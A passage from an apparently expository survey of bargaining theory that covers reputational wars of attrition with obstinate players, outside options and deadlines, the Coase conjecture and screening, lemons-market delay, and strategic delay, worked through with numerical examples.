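A player is strong in this model if the opponent thinks the player is likely to be obstinate, if the player is patient, or if the player's demand is modest. Patience helps indirectly. An impatient player 1 loses more by waiting, so player 2 has to concede faster to keep player 1 indifferent, and player 2's reputation for obstinacy then grows faster too. In the example, doubling player 1's discount rate to 0.2 doubles player 2's concession rate to 0.4 and cuts player 2's time from 23.0 to 11.5. The two players' times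 are now equal, so the increase in player 1's impatience has cancelled its tenfold advantage in reputation.

A larger demand gives a player more if the opponent concedes, but it slows the growth of the player's own reputation. Suppose player 2 still demands 0.6, both discount rates are 0.1, and player 2 thinks player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.1 whatever player 1 demands. If player 1 demands 0.7 instead of 0.6, the chance of an immediate concession falls from 90% to 78%, but player 1's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to about 0.63. A demand of 0.8 is too high because it leaves the sides evenly matched, so player 2 never concedes at once and player 1 expects 0.40.

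In the full model, obstinate types differ in their demands, and a flexible player chooses which type to imitate. The more often flexible players make a particular demand, the less likely the opponent thinks it is that a player making it is obstinate. In equilibrium, flexible players therefore randomize among several demands that bring the same payoff. Abreu and Gul prove that every equilibrium leads to the same distribution of outcomes. They also show that a player who is vastly more patient than a flexible opponent can get nearly all of the largest demand made by any obstinate type.

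### When obstinacy becomes rare

Even a 1% chance that someone will never accept a profitable deal may seem high. Abreu and Gul therefore let the probability of obstinacy shrink towards zero on both sides at comparable rates. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, works out the case in which both players have the same small probability $z$. The player with the lower concession rate, $\lambda_i$, must concede at the start with probability

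$$1 - z^{\,1-\lambda_i/\lambda_j}$$

As $z$ shrinks, this approaches 1. One side gives in immediately, and delay disappears.

Comparing the two rates shows that player $i$ wins if $r_i/(1-a_i)$ is smaller than $r_j/(1-a_j)$. Player $i$ is sure to win against any incompatible demand by demanding $r_j/(r_i+r_j)$, so neither player can be pushed below the share this formula gives them. With discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the more patient player gets two thirds. Rubinstein's model gives the same division when both players make offers equally often and in quick succession, even though it has no obstinate players.

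This division requires that players can imitate obstinate types with a wide range of demands. If every possible share is within $\varepsilon$ of one that some obstinate type demands, the loss from delay is at most $4\varepsilon$ once obstinacy is rare enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 4%. If obstinate players make only a few customary demands, delay still vanishes in almost all cases, but the division depends on those demands.

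The exception is a tie, in which $r_1/(1-a_1)$ equals $r_2/(1-a_2)$. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel analysed such a case in 1995. If two equally patient players can imitate only obstinate types that demand 0.6 or more, they both demand 0.6 and together lose a fifth of the pie, no matter how rare obstinate types are. If they could also imitate a type that demands 0.51, they would lose only 2%.

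Abreu and Gul point out that the slightest difference between the players breaks the tie in the limit, as the probability of obstinacy goes to zero, but that probability may have to be tiny before the limit is a good approximation. Suppose two equally patient players demand 0.60 and 0.61 and each is obstinate with probability 1%. By the formula above, the greedier one concedes at the start only 11% of the time. To raise this to 90%, the probability of obstinacy would have to fall to $10^{-40}$. For two sides that look much alike, the tie is therefore a better guide than the limit. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, work mainly with fixed probabilities of obstinacy for a different reason: both eBay negotiations and laboratory experiments show more delay and disagreement than we would expect if players were almost certain to be flexible.

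### Where obstinacy comes from

The model assumes that some players are obstinate. They might be following a rule of thumb or a convention, but Abreu and Gul don't explain why anyone would insist on exactly 60%, and the model's sharp predictions could depend on this assumption.

Shinsuke Kambe proposed a more natural story in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1999). All players start out flexible and demand whatever they like. Each then has a small probability of becoming attached to the demand and unable to lower it, as might happen to a negotiator whose pride becomes involved. Abreu and Gul report that when such attachment is rare, the division is the same as in their own model with a rich set of demands, so this result does not depend on obstinate players having fixed demands from the start.

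Alexander Wolitzky (2012) weakened a different assumption, that players correctly anticipate each other's strategies. He asked how large a share a player can guarantee by announcing a stance and having a small chance of being bound by it, when the opponent is rational but may hold almost any belief about what the player will do if not bound. The guaranteed share is far larger than the chance of being bound. The best stance to announce is a demand for a share that rises over time to make up for the delay, rather than a fixed share.

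In the model of *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), stubborn players know from the start that they won't be able to back down, and they choose their demands with that in mind. Sanktjohanser gives the example of Theresa May, who as British prime minister drew public "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations. A leader usually knows better than foreign counterparts how much political damage retreating from such a line would do at home, and would choose where to draw it accordingly.

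Both players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they agree at once, and otherwise the usual war of attrition begins. Suppose each player is stubborn with probability 0.1. In one equilibrium, everyone demands either 1/3 or 4/5. Flexible players choose the lower demand 38% of the time and stubborn ones 23% of the time. When the demands differ, the player who asked for 4/5 gives in at once with probability of about 72%. The expected payoff is 0.371 for a flexible player and 0.362 for a stubborn one. The gap is small because a flexible player's only advantage is being able to give in once it is certain that the opponent is stubborn, and that moment comes so late that discounting removes most of the advantage's value.

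What keeps players from making some other demand, such as 1/2, is the opponent's reaction. The opponent takes any unexpected demand as proof of flexibility and refuses to yield to it. Such beliefs can support a great many equilibria. As stubbornness becomes rare, each player's payoff in an equilibrium with demands $\alpha_1 < 1/2$ and $\alpha_2 > 1-\alpha_1$ approaches

$$\frac12 - \frac{\left(\frac12-\alpha_1\right)^2}{\alpha_2-\frac12}$$

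With demands of 0.05 and 0.96, this payoff is about 0.06, so 88% of the pie is lost even though almost nobody is stubborn. Other demands can produce any payoff between 0 and 1/2. In Abreu and Gul's model, outcomes become more efficient as stubborn players become rarer, but here the range of possible outcomes only widens.

Holding out doesn't have to be a sign of stubbornness. If half of all players are stubborn, there is an equilibrium in which they demand 1/3 and flexible players demand 4/5. Stubborn players demand less because two of them with incompatible demands would both get nothing. A flexible player immediately accepts an opponent's demand for 1/3. Delay occurs only when two flexible players meet, each having revealed by demanding 4/5 that it could yield.

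These results depend on what players infer from an unexpected demand. If they had to give some weight to the possibility that it came from a stubborn player, the only symmetric equilibrium in which both types make the same demands would be the one where everyone asks for half. Adding a few obstinate players who always demand exactly half has the same effect once all forms of obstinacy are rare. Abreu and Gul's unique prediction therefore depends less on obstinacy itself than on obstinate players who would make the same demand however others might respond. Kambe's players choose their demands before they know whether they will be bound by them, so a demand can't reveal whether a player will be bound.

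### Having somewhere else to go

Holding out works only if the opponent would rather accept a bad deal than walk away. Suppose both players demand 0.6, but each has an alternative worth 0.45. Conceding would bring only 0.4, so a player convinced that the other was obstinate would leave, and looking obstinate would gain nothing. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, prove that when leaving is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand, there is a unique equilibrium, in which each flexible player reveals its flexibility as soon as possible. They reach a similar conclusion when the alternative becomes available only later or when only one side has one.

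In their model, everyone knows what the alternatives are worth. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) instead considers a buyer who privately knows the value of both the good and the alternative. If there are many possible values and demands, and commitment to a fixed price is rare, the buyer immediately either accepts the seller's price or leaves, so nothing is lost to delay, but some buyers go elsewhere.

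A deadline works differently because it threatens both sides with getting nothing. If the negotiation may collapse at a hazard rate $h$, a player who waits risks losing everything they could get by conceding, so the opponent's concession rate must rise to compensate. In the formula for $\lambda_i$, $r_j$ becomes $r_j + h$. With demands of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard rate of $h = 0.3$ raises each side's concession rate from 0.2 to 0.8. If the players know roughly when the deadline will fall, the risk grows as it approaches, and settlements become more frequent. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025) report in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* that Jack Fanning's 2016 analysis of uncertain deadlines found that the rate of settlement moves steadily in one direction when the possible dates lie close together.

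### The threat to go to court

Ekmekci and Zhang study disputes that a court, an arbitrator or a war could settle. Their obstinate players have a justified claim that would stand up in court, and flexible players don't. A justified player 1 gets occasional opportunities to issue an ultimatum, for example when new evidence turns up, and always takes them. An unjustified player 1 can bluff at any time. On receiving an ultimatum, player 2 either gives in or lets the court decide.

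When player 1 can threaten a lawsuit, *not* threatening one is also informative. If justified players issue ultimatums more often than unjustified ones, each day without an ultimatum is evidence that player 1 has no case, which slows the growth of player 1's reputation. If unjustified players bluff often enough, silence improves the reputation instead. In equilibrium, an unjustified player 1 bluffs more and more often at first, then stops once player 2's reputation has passed a certain level, because player 2 would probably accept the challenge.

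The unjustified player can gain from the option to issue an ultimatum only if its initial reputation is neither very high nor very low. When justified claims are rare, the option always hurts it. With a rich set of demands, the division is the same as in Abreu and Gul's model if opportunities for a justified ultimatum arrive at a rate below player 1's discount rate. If they arrive at a higher rate, player 1 gets the share it would get if its discount rate equalled the arrival rate. For example, if both players have discount rates of 0.1, player 1's share is one half when opportunities arrive at a rate of 0.05, but only a quarter when they arrive at a rate of 0.3.

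California, Illinois and Texas bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action to gain an advantage in settlement talks, New York bars only threats of criminal action, and Michigan has no rule. The usual argument for a ban is that the threat gives the side making it an unfair advantage. Ekmekci and Zhang's result weakens that argument, at least where the other side can infer something from the absence of a threat.

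### Private information about patience and costs

In Abreu and Gul's model, the players know each other's discount rates. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) keeps player A's discount rate known, but A does not know whether player B is patient or impatient. One might expect delay, because a patient B would want to show that it is patient.

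With obstinate players of the usual kind, hardly any delay occurs when obstinacy is rare. The impatient Bs concede in the first phase of the war of attrition, and the patient ones in the second. Suppose 90% of Bs are impatient and B concedes at a rate of 0.2, with no concession at the start. The first phase lasts 11.5 units of time however rare obstinacy is. The whole contest lasts 23 units if B is obstinate with probability 1%, 46 if the probability is one in ten thousand, and 92 if it is one in a hundred million. Player A must therefore prepare to fight mostly against the patient type, even though that type is uncommon. As the probability of obstinacy approaches zero, A settles immediately on the terms that would apply if B were certainly patient. If A's discount rate is 0.1 and B's is either 0.1 or 0.3, A gets about half, but would get three quarters from an opponent known to be impatient.

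The result changes once B can also delay making a first demand. In the usual model, an obstinate player makes a demand at once, so silence would reveal that B is flexible. Abreu and colleagues add obstinate types that wait for various lengths of time before making a demand. A patient B can then show patience by staying silent, while keeping a reputation for obstinacy. If impatient Bs are common enough, they either concede early or imitate the patient ones by waiting for a while, and there is substantial delay even when obstinacy is extremely rare. Player A does better than against an opponent known to be patient, because many impatient Bs reveal themselves. If patient Bs are common, delay disappears again.

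Private information about costs can bring delay back without any silent types. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023), a buyer who values a good at 1 makes an offer to a seller whose production cost is either high or low, and the seller accepts or names a higher price. If the two possible costs are 0.1 and 0.7 and both sides are equally patient, the buyer can offer 0.85, and either type of seller will accept immediately. If the buyer offers 0.55 instead, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can refuse forever without pretending. It then demands the entire value of the good. A low-cost seller would like to make the same demand, and only a long enough delay after the demand keeps low-cost sellers from always making it.

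The low offer benefits the buyer if low-cost sellers are common enough and the two costs are far enough apart. With costs as close as 0.1 and 0.2, the buyer could get both sellers to agree at 0.6. To separate them, the buyer would have to offer no more than 0.2, and a low-cost seller could then successfully hold out for almost 0.9. Pei and Vairo find that delay persists, however rare obstinacy becomes, exactly when both conditions hold. Uncertainty about patience doesn't cause this persistent delay with the usual obstinate types, because even a very patient seller would rather accept a low profit than none.

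### One reputation in several negotiations

Governments, large companies and indebted states often negotiate with several parties at once, and each party can see what the others get. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player in two simultaneous disputes who is either obstinate in both or flexible in both. All concessions are public, so conceding in one dispute reveals to the other opponent that the central player is flexible. A flexible central player who gives in to one opponent therefore gives in to the other immediately.

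For example, a company might be in a dispute over 3 units of surplus with a large union and over 1 unit with a small one. In each dispute, both sides demand 60% of the surplus, and everyone has the same discount rate. The large union is obstinate with probability 10%, the company with probability 4% and the small union with probability 1%. One can use the formulas to calculate each flexible player's expected payoff when the two disputes are separate and when everyone can see both.

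| Player | Separate disputes | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Large union | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Small union | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In separate disputes, the company would concede to the large union at the start with probability 60%, and the small union would concede to the company with probability 75%. When the disputes are public, the large union does not concede at first, since it already has the strongest reputation. During that time, each day the company waits delays both settlements, but only the small union might give in. To make waiting worthwhile for the company, the small union has to concede at four times the usual rate, so its reputation grows four times as fast. The company's reputation now lags behind, so the company has to compensate by conceding to *both* unions at the start with a probability of about 29%.

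A larger stake in the main dispute makes this worse for the company and better for the small union. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why minor creditors who refuse to join a government debt restructuring sometimes get surprisingly good terms. Linking the disputes changes nobody's payoff if the central player's reputation is at least as strong as each opponent's, or if the two opponents are equally strong.

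The company's loss doesn't go away as obstinacy becomes rare. The figures in the table depend only on the ratios between the three probabilities, so dividing all three probabilities by a thousand would leave the payoffs unchanged. The loss may persist partly because everyone is assumed to be equally patient and to make the same demand. Delay also survives between two players in this tied case.

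## Learning a buyer's value by lowering the price

In the reputation models, each player doubts whether the other can yield. Now suppose neither player is obstinate, but only the buyer knows their own value for the good. The seller can learn this value by starting with a high price and lowering it after each refusal, which economists call screening.

In the standard model, only the seller makes offers, naming a new price each period until the buyer accepts. Both sides have the same discount factor $\delta$, and everyone knows the seller's cost, which we can set at zero. The same mathematics describes a shop that sells a durable good to many customers. A 60% chance that the buyer has a high value then becomes a 60% share of customers who do. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, show that the two problems are equivalent as long as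 nobody reacts to what a single customer does.

### Why buyers with high values accept first

As in the earlier example of the house, buyers with high values accept first because they lose more by waiting. To prove this, suppose a buyer with value $v$ is willing to accept the current price, and consider a second buyer with a higher value $v'$. The second buyer gains $v'-v$ more than the first by accepting now. The second can gain at most $\delta(v'-v)$ more by waiting, because the first could copy whatever the second would do after a refusal, and the good would arrive at least one period late. The second buyer therefore strictly prefers to accept. Economists call this pattern the skimming property, and Ausubel and colleagues credit the general proof to Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*.

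Each refusal therefore lowers the seller's estimate of the buyer's value, whereas holding out in a war of attrition suggests a high value. This is because the buyer here can buy the good at any time, and the price falls as they wait.

The proof depends on discounting. If each round instead cost every buyer the same fixed amount, buyers with high values would lose no more by waiting than other buyers. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1986 model by Motty Perry with such fixed costs, in which trade happens in the first round or never.

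### Two offers

Suppose the buyer's value is 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, the discount factor is 0.9, and the seller can make only two offers. In the second round, a seller who believes the value is 3 with probability $\mu$ can ask for 3 and earn $3\mu$ on average, or ask for 1 and sell for certain. The seller asks for 3 if $\mu$ is above 1/3 and for 1 if it is below.

Now suppose the seller first asks for just under 3, say 2.99. If a high-value buyer always accepted, the seller would infer from a refusal that the value was 1 and would then ask for 1. The high-value buyer could therefore refuse and gain $0.9\times(3-1)=1.8$ instead of 0.01. If a high-value buyer always refused, the seller would learn nothing and ask for 3 in the second round, so the buyer would do better to accept 2.99. The high-value buyer must therefore randomise, accepting with probability 2/3. A refusal then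 comes from a high-value buyer with probability $0.6\times 1/3=0.2$ and from a low-value buyer with probability 0.4, so the seller believes after a refusal that the value is high with probability 1/3. At exactly that belief, the seller is willing to ask for either 1 or 3. The seller asks for 1 after about 0.6% of refusals, which makes the high-value buyer indifferent between accepting 2.99 and refusing it.

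At a price of exactly 3, the buyer gains nothing in either round and would be willing to accept less often. But then the seller would do better by asking for 2.99, and better still by asking for 2.999, so no price would be best. In equilibrium, the buyer therefore also accepts 3 with probability 2/3, and the seller asks for 3 in both rounds.

| First price | High-value buyer's response | Belief after a refusal | Second price | Expected revenue |
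|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always accepts, as does the low-value buyer | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Always accepts | 0 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | Accepts with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.74 |

A high-value buyer who expects a price of 1 in the second round will pay at most 1.2 in the first, so 1.2 is the highest price at which the seller can learn everything in the first round. Asking for 3 twice brings in $0.4\times3=1.2$ from the first round and $0.9\times0.2\times3=0.54$ from the second, for a total of 1.74. A single final offer of 3 would bring in 1.80, so the seller loses 0.06 by being able to ask again.

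### When the seller can always make another offer

After two refusals in this example, the seller knows that the buyer's value is 1 and could still sell at that price. The seller will do so if the rules allow it, and high-value buyers will anticipate this.

With no limit on the number of offers, the seller's prices are 1.38, 1.20 and 1.00. We find them by working backwards. The last price is 1, so a high-value buyer will pay up to 1.20 one round earlier and up to 1.38 two rounds earlier. The high-value buyer accepts the first offer with probability 2/3 and always accepts the second. A refusal of the first offer therefore again moves the seller's belief from 0.6 to 1/3. Revenue is only 1.09. A seller who could promise never to lower the price would ask for 3 forever and earn 1.80, and Nancy Stokey proved in 1979 that no other price schedule would do better.

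Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller of a durable good who can change the price very often loses almost all power to charge more than the lowest price. Gul and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mineral-water seller at a spring, who can change the price at will. Coase's conjecture is that customers won't buy until the price is low, because they know it soon will be. The competing argument is that the seller will lower the price through every level so quickly that each customer pays their full value.

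In the example, the opening price approaches 1 as offers become more frequent, because the number of offers doesn't increase. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, the prices become 1.04, 1.02 and 1.00. The seller still makes at most three offers, which now take very little time. Once the seller believes the probability that the value is 3 is below 1/3, the seller prefers to end the game by asking for 1. Each earlier round at a higher price is worth the delay only if about one and a half times as many high-value buyers would accept in that round as in the next. The probabilities of acceptance can't add up to more than 1, which limits the number of rounds. Even a seller who is 99% sure that the value is 3 makes no more than 12 offers. With weekly offers and a discount rate of 10% a year, this seller starts at about 1.04.

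Fudenberg et al. and Gul et al. proved a general result for a buyer whose lowest possible value exceeds the seller's cost. Under a mild condition on the values near the lowest one, there is almost always a single equilibrium outcome, and the good is sold after a finite number of offers. As the time between offers shrinks, the first price approaches the lowest value and the delay approaches zero. A privately known value therefore can't explain a long delay by itself. Delay could still come from a limit on how often the seller can make offers, or from a seller who is much more patient than the buyer.

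*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) studies a seller who can use any selling procedure in each period but can't commit to future ones. When the buyer has two possible values, the seller does no better than by naming prices. KyungMin Kim adds a small chance that the seller is committed to a price it chose rationally. Unless this commitment is likely enough, both committed and uncommitted sellers charge the buyer's lowest possible value, and there is still no delay. Abreu and Gul's obstinate players have much larger effects because their demands are fixed rather than chosen.

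Letting the buyer make offers as well may also change little. Ausubel and colleagues report what they call the silence theorem, which says that if the two sides alternate offers quickly enough, the buyer never makes a serious one. A serious offer would reveal a fairly high value, and the seller could then insist on about half of it, whereas a buyer who reveals nothing soon gets a low price. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year, offers less than 21 months apart are quick enough. The theorem assumes that strategies depend on past prices only through beliefs, and that players can't choose how long to wait before replying, which would give the buyer another way to prove a low value.

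### When the gain from trade may be tiny

The game ends in the example because every buyer will accept a price of 1, and the seller makes a profit at that price. If the buyer's value might be arbitrarily close to the seller's cost, no profitable price is acceptable to every buyer. The seller always prefers to charge a little more than cost, so some buyers always remain.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost is zero. One equilibrium still fits Coase's conjecture. In it, the seller's first price is

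$$p=\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta}}{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the seller's opening price is 4.2% of the highest value with weekly offers and 1.6% with daily offers, compared with 50% for a seller who can commit to a fixed price. It takes about 16 weeks for half the buyers to purchase when offers are weekly, and still about six weeks when they are daily.

*Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) found very different equilibria, in which the seller keeps a reputation for cutting the price slowly. For example, the price might start at 0.5 and fall by 1% a year. If the seller departs from this schedule, buyers expect the low prices of the first equilibrium from then on and refuse to pay more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 45% of buyers purchase immediately, and a buyer with a value of 0.3 waits about 60 years. The seller earns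 0.248, almost as much as the 0.25 available with full commitment. After the first sales, the seller has no reason to cut the price faster, because keeping to the schedule is worth 0.023 and abandoning it is worth only 0.006 with weekly offers.

As offers become more frequent, equilibria of this kind can give the seller any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit. They can't exist when there is a minimum gain from trade, because the seller would then eventually offer a price equal to the buyer's lowest possible value, whatever had happened before. The threat of low prices would therefore have no effect in the last round, so it would have none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

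Economists disagree about how seriously to take these slow equilibria. Assuming that a buyer's response to a price never depends on earlier prices excludes many of them. Ausubel and colleagues object that this is like studying a repeated prisoner's dilemma and assuming that nobody reacts to past behaviour. Even under this assumption, Gul and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria when the buyer's possible values are evenly spread, although the first price approaches zero in all of them. The theory's prediction depends on whether the smallest possible gain is zero or just very small, which is uncomfortable because real bargainers could hardly tell the difference.

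Results like this, in which a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, are called folk theorems. A recent example is *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025), which concerns goods the buyer can discard at no cost. It discusses a data broker who learns about a producer's preferences from rejected offers. Competition can also restore high prices. Gul and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Gul that when there are two or more sellers, equilibrium does not restrict their total profit.

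### When the hidden fact matters to both sides

In the models so far, the seller's cost is fixed. Often, though, one side has private information that determines what the good is worth to both, such as the condition of a used car. Robert Evans and Daniel Vincent each studied this case in 1989, and *Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) gave a general solution. In their models, the seller knows the quality, and the buyer makes all the offers and gradually raises them. The buyer learns about quality only from the seller's refusals.

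Consider a car of unknown quality.

| | Low quality (probability 60%) | High quality (probability 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the seller | 0 | 2 |
| Worth to the buyer | 1 | 3 |

Trade always produces a gain of 1. But owners of good cars won't sell for less than 2, and an average car is worth only 1.8 to the buyer. If every owner sold at 2, the buyer would lose money, so the buyer has to learn something about quality before offering that much.

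The last offer is 2, which every owner accepts. An owner of a bad car must be indifferent between accepting an offer and waiting for the next, so the offer before it is $2\delta$, the one before that is $2\delta^2$, and so on. The share of owners who accept each offer follows from the buyer's indifference between making that offer and skipping to the next price $p$. Skipping saves one period of delay, which is worth $(1-\delta)V$, where $V$ is the buyer's expected profit from the later rounds. But the buyer then pays an extra $(1-\delta)p$ to each owner who would have taken the lower offer. The two are equal when the share of owners who accept the lower offer is $V/p$. When $V$ is small, very few owners accept and the buyer learns very little.

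Applying this condition in every round gives a simple rule for the share $m$ of owners who accept, except in the first and last rounds:

$$m_{\text{next}} = m_{\text{now}}\times\frac{\text{next offer}}{\text{worth of a bad car to the buyer}}$$

A bad car is worth 1 to the buyer. The number of owners who accept falls from round to round while offers are below 1 and rises once they are above 1. If the discount factor is 0.99, the buyer makes at most 137 offers.

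| Offers | Price | Chance that trade happens in this stretch |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.51 to 0.54 | 19% |
| Next 120 | 0.55 to 1.81 | 0.3% |
| Last 10 | 1.83 to 2.00 | 81% |

In the limit of very frequent offers, 20% of owners sell immediately at 0.5, and all the others sell at 2 after a long delay with no sales. The rule explains why the first price is 0.5. The share of owners who accept falls almost to zero as offers rise towards 1, and takes equally long to recover as offers rise from 1 to 2. Since the last offer is twice 1, the first must be half of 1. An owner of a bad car is indifferent between 0.5 now and 2 later, so the delay must reduce the value of a payment by three quarters. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this takes about 14 years.

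The impasse lasts because the buyer gains nothing by ending it. After the first burst of sales, half of the remaining cars are good, and they are worth exactly 2 to the buyer on average, counting good and bad cars together. Buying at 2 would therefore bring no profit. In the model with private values, by contrast, a seller can always make some profit by selling at the lowest value, and so wants to finish quickly.

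This delay wastes more than the hidden information requires. Total gains are only 0.4 out of a possible 1. If the buyer could make just one offer, the buyer would offer zero (or a penny), owners of bad cars would accept, and the gains would be 0.6. Deneckere and Liang note that repeated bargaining can do worse than a single offer. If all owners of bad cars sold at 0.5 immediately and the others still waited, the gains would be 0.7 and no owner would be worse off. But then the buyer would know that anyone who refused had a good car and would offer 2 at once, so owners of bad cars would refuse 0.5. The same obstacle prevented full revelation in the two-offer example.

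Long delay occurs only if an average car is worth less to the buyer than a good car is worth to its owner. In the example, this means that more than half the cars are bad. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the delay disappears if 49% of the cars are bad, but 98% of owners wait the full 14 years if 51% are bad. With realistic gaps between offers, the change would be more gradual.

The delay grows as bad cars become less valuable to the buyer, reaching about 28 years if they are worth 0.5 instead of 1. In *Bargaining With Common Values*, Vincent gives an example in which the two sides rationally break off negotiations even though both know that trade would benefit them.

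Whether trade comes in bursts or proceeds smoothly depends on the gains from trade. Gerardi and Maestri (2017), in *Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons*, report that William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz found smooth trade when the gain on the best quality shrinks to zero. Gerardi and Maestri let the parties trade a good in parts, as when a bank sells securitised loans to a pension fund. If each further part brings a smaller gain, the buyer alternates between offering a low price for everything that remains, which only the owner of a low-quality good would accept, and a high price for a small part, which any owner would accept. The owner of a high-quality good then sells gradually, while the owner of a low-quality good does the same for a time and then sells all the rest at a discount. Impasses become shorter, but the buyer loses the bargaining power that came from being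 willing to wait, and the buyer's profit falls to zero in the limit. If the gains are constant or increase with the amount sold, as they may when the parties are trading control of a company, dividing the good makes no difference.

Gradual revelation can also occur when both sides make offers and neither discounts the future. In *Sequential bargaining with pure common values* (Schweinzer 2006), two co-owners take turns offering to buy each other out, each raising their previous offer, and only one knows whether the property is valuable. If it is worthless, the informed owner keeps raising the offer for a while to hide this, then randomises between raising it and accepting the other's offer. Each raise makes the other owner more confident that the property is valuable, but the offers are also rising, so both eventually want to sell.

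### Not knowing what the other side knows

In the standard model, the buyer knows how uncertain the seller is about the buyer's value. Yossi Feinberg and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed in 2005 that delay can return when the buyer doesn't know this. Suppose the seller may have learned that the buyer's value is 3, and the buyer can't tell whether this has happened. An informed seller would never lower the price to 1. If uninformed sellers always cut the price quickly, a seller who kept it high would look informed, and a high-value buyer would stop waiting for a discount. An uninformed seller could therefore gain by keeping the price high too. As a result, the buyer can't be sure what a high price means, and both sides have a reason to wait and learn more.

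Anton Tsoy's work suggests that even very good information may not prevent delay. In *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Private Correlated Values* (Tsoy, 2014), the buyer's and seller's values are so closely related that each side can estimate the other's almost exactly from its own. In some equilibria, both sides still lose time screening each other through a series of offers, although they would agree at once if everyone knew both values exactly. Tsoy's *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure* shows that efficient outcomes are also possible in the limit, so delay is not inevitable.

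### Other trading partners and deadlines

A seller can more credibly refuse to lower the price when another customer is available. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole, in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities*, study a seller who becomes more pessimistic about a buyer's value after each refusal and can turn to a new buyer or keep the good. In the two-value example, suppose the seller can meet a new buyer in each period. Asking each new buyer for 3 gives the seller an expected payoff of 2.81, so after a refusal the seller does better by moving on than by selling to the same buyer for 1. High-value buyers know this and accept 3 immediately. The seller therefore learns each buyer's value in one round, which was impossible with only one buyer.

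*Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options* (Chang, 2016) shows that a seller who doesn't know what the buyer's alternative is worth may want delay, even when able to commit to future prices. Suppose 80% of buyers value the good at 10 and have an alternative worth 4, while the rest value it at 5 and have an alternative worth 1. The first group will pay up to 6 and the second up to 4. A price of 6 earns the seller 4.8 on average, and a price of 4 earns 4.

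The seller can do better by asking for 6 now and promising a price of 3.33 after about five years, when a 10% discount rate has reduced the value of payoffs by 40%. Waiting is worth 1 to low-value buyers and 4 to high-value buyers, the same as their alternatives. Low-value buyers are therefore willing to wait, high-value buyers have no reason to, and the seller's revenue rises to 5.2. A lottery for an immediate sale wouldn't work as well, because buyers who lost could still take their alternatives. Buyers who choose the delayed offer must give up their alternatives while they wait.

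Without commitment, the outcome depends on when the alternative becomes available. Chang reports that Simon Board and Marek Pycia proved in 2014 that if it is available from the start, every buyer either accepts the first price or leaves at once. Buyers who would gain little from a discount don't stay for one, so the seller has no reason to offer it. If the alternative arrives at a random time that only the buyer observes, equilibria with delay exist, even if it usually arrives almost immediately. For a brief initial period, the two sides bargain as if there were no alternative, so the low prices that Coase predicted are a possible outcome. As in Ausubel and Deneckere's equilibria, the threat of those low prices can deter the seller from cutting the price too early.

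A deadline also lets the seller hold out, as the two-offer example showed. Suppose the seller can change the price every few minutes but trade becomes impossible after a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The values are again 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. In the limit of very frequent offers, the seller asks for 3 throughout the year. The buyer accepts immediately in 37% of cases, during the year in only 3%, and right at the deadline in 20%. In the remaining 40%, the buyer's value is 1 and there is no sale.

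Because some high-value buyers hold out, the seller still thinks a high value is likely enough to make waiting for the deadline worthwhile. As the deadline approaches, the wait gets shorter and a slightly lower probability is enough, so a few more high-value buyers can accept. The seller earns about 1.74, compared with barely more than 1 without a deadline. This works only if the deadline is binding. After it passes, the seller and a buyer with a value of 1 would both gain by trading anyway, and high-value buyers who expected this would refuse to pay 3.

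## Waiting in order to prove a weak interest in the deal

When a seller lowers the price step by step, a low-value buyer can only refuse and wait for the next offer. If offers come quickly, a refusal takes so little time that it proves almost nothing. Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) changes one rule by letting a player who receives an offer decide how long to wait before replying. A buyer can then wait a long time to signal that the good is not worth much to them.

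The seller and the buyer take turns making offers, with a short minimum time between them. A player who refuses an offer commits to a waiting time, during which neither side can make an offer. The buyer's value is either $h$ or the lower amount $l$, and only the buyer knows which. The seller's cost is zero, and both sides discount at rate $r$.

### How long the buyer has to wait

If the seller knew the buyer's value, the two would trade immediately at the price in Rubinstein's model, which is about half the value when replies can be quick. In the separating equilibrium, the seller opens by asking for $h/2$. A high-value buyer accepts. A low-value buyer refuses, waits for a time $T$ and then offers $l/2$, which the seller accepts.

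The wait convinces the seller only if a high-value buyer would not copy it. Accepting the opening price gives that buyer $h/2$, while copying gives $h - l/2$ after a delay of $T$. The low-value buyer waits just long enough to make the two equal:

$$\frac{h}{2}=e^{-rT}\left(h-\frac{l}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T=\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{2h-l}{h}$$

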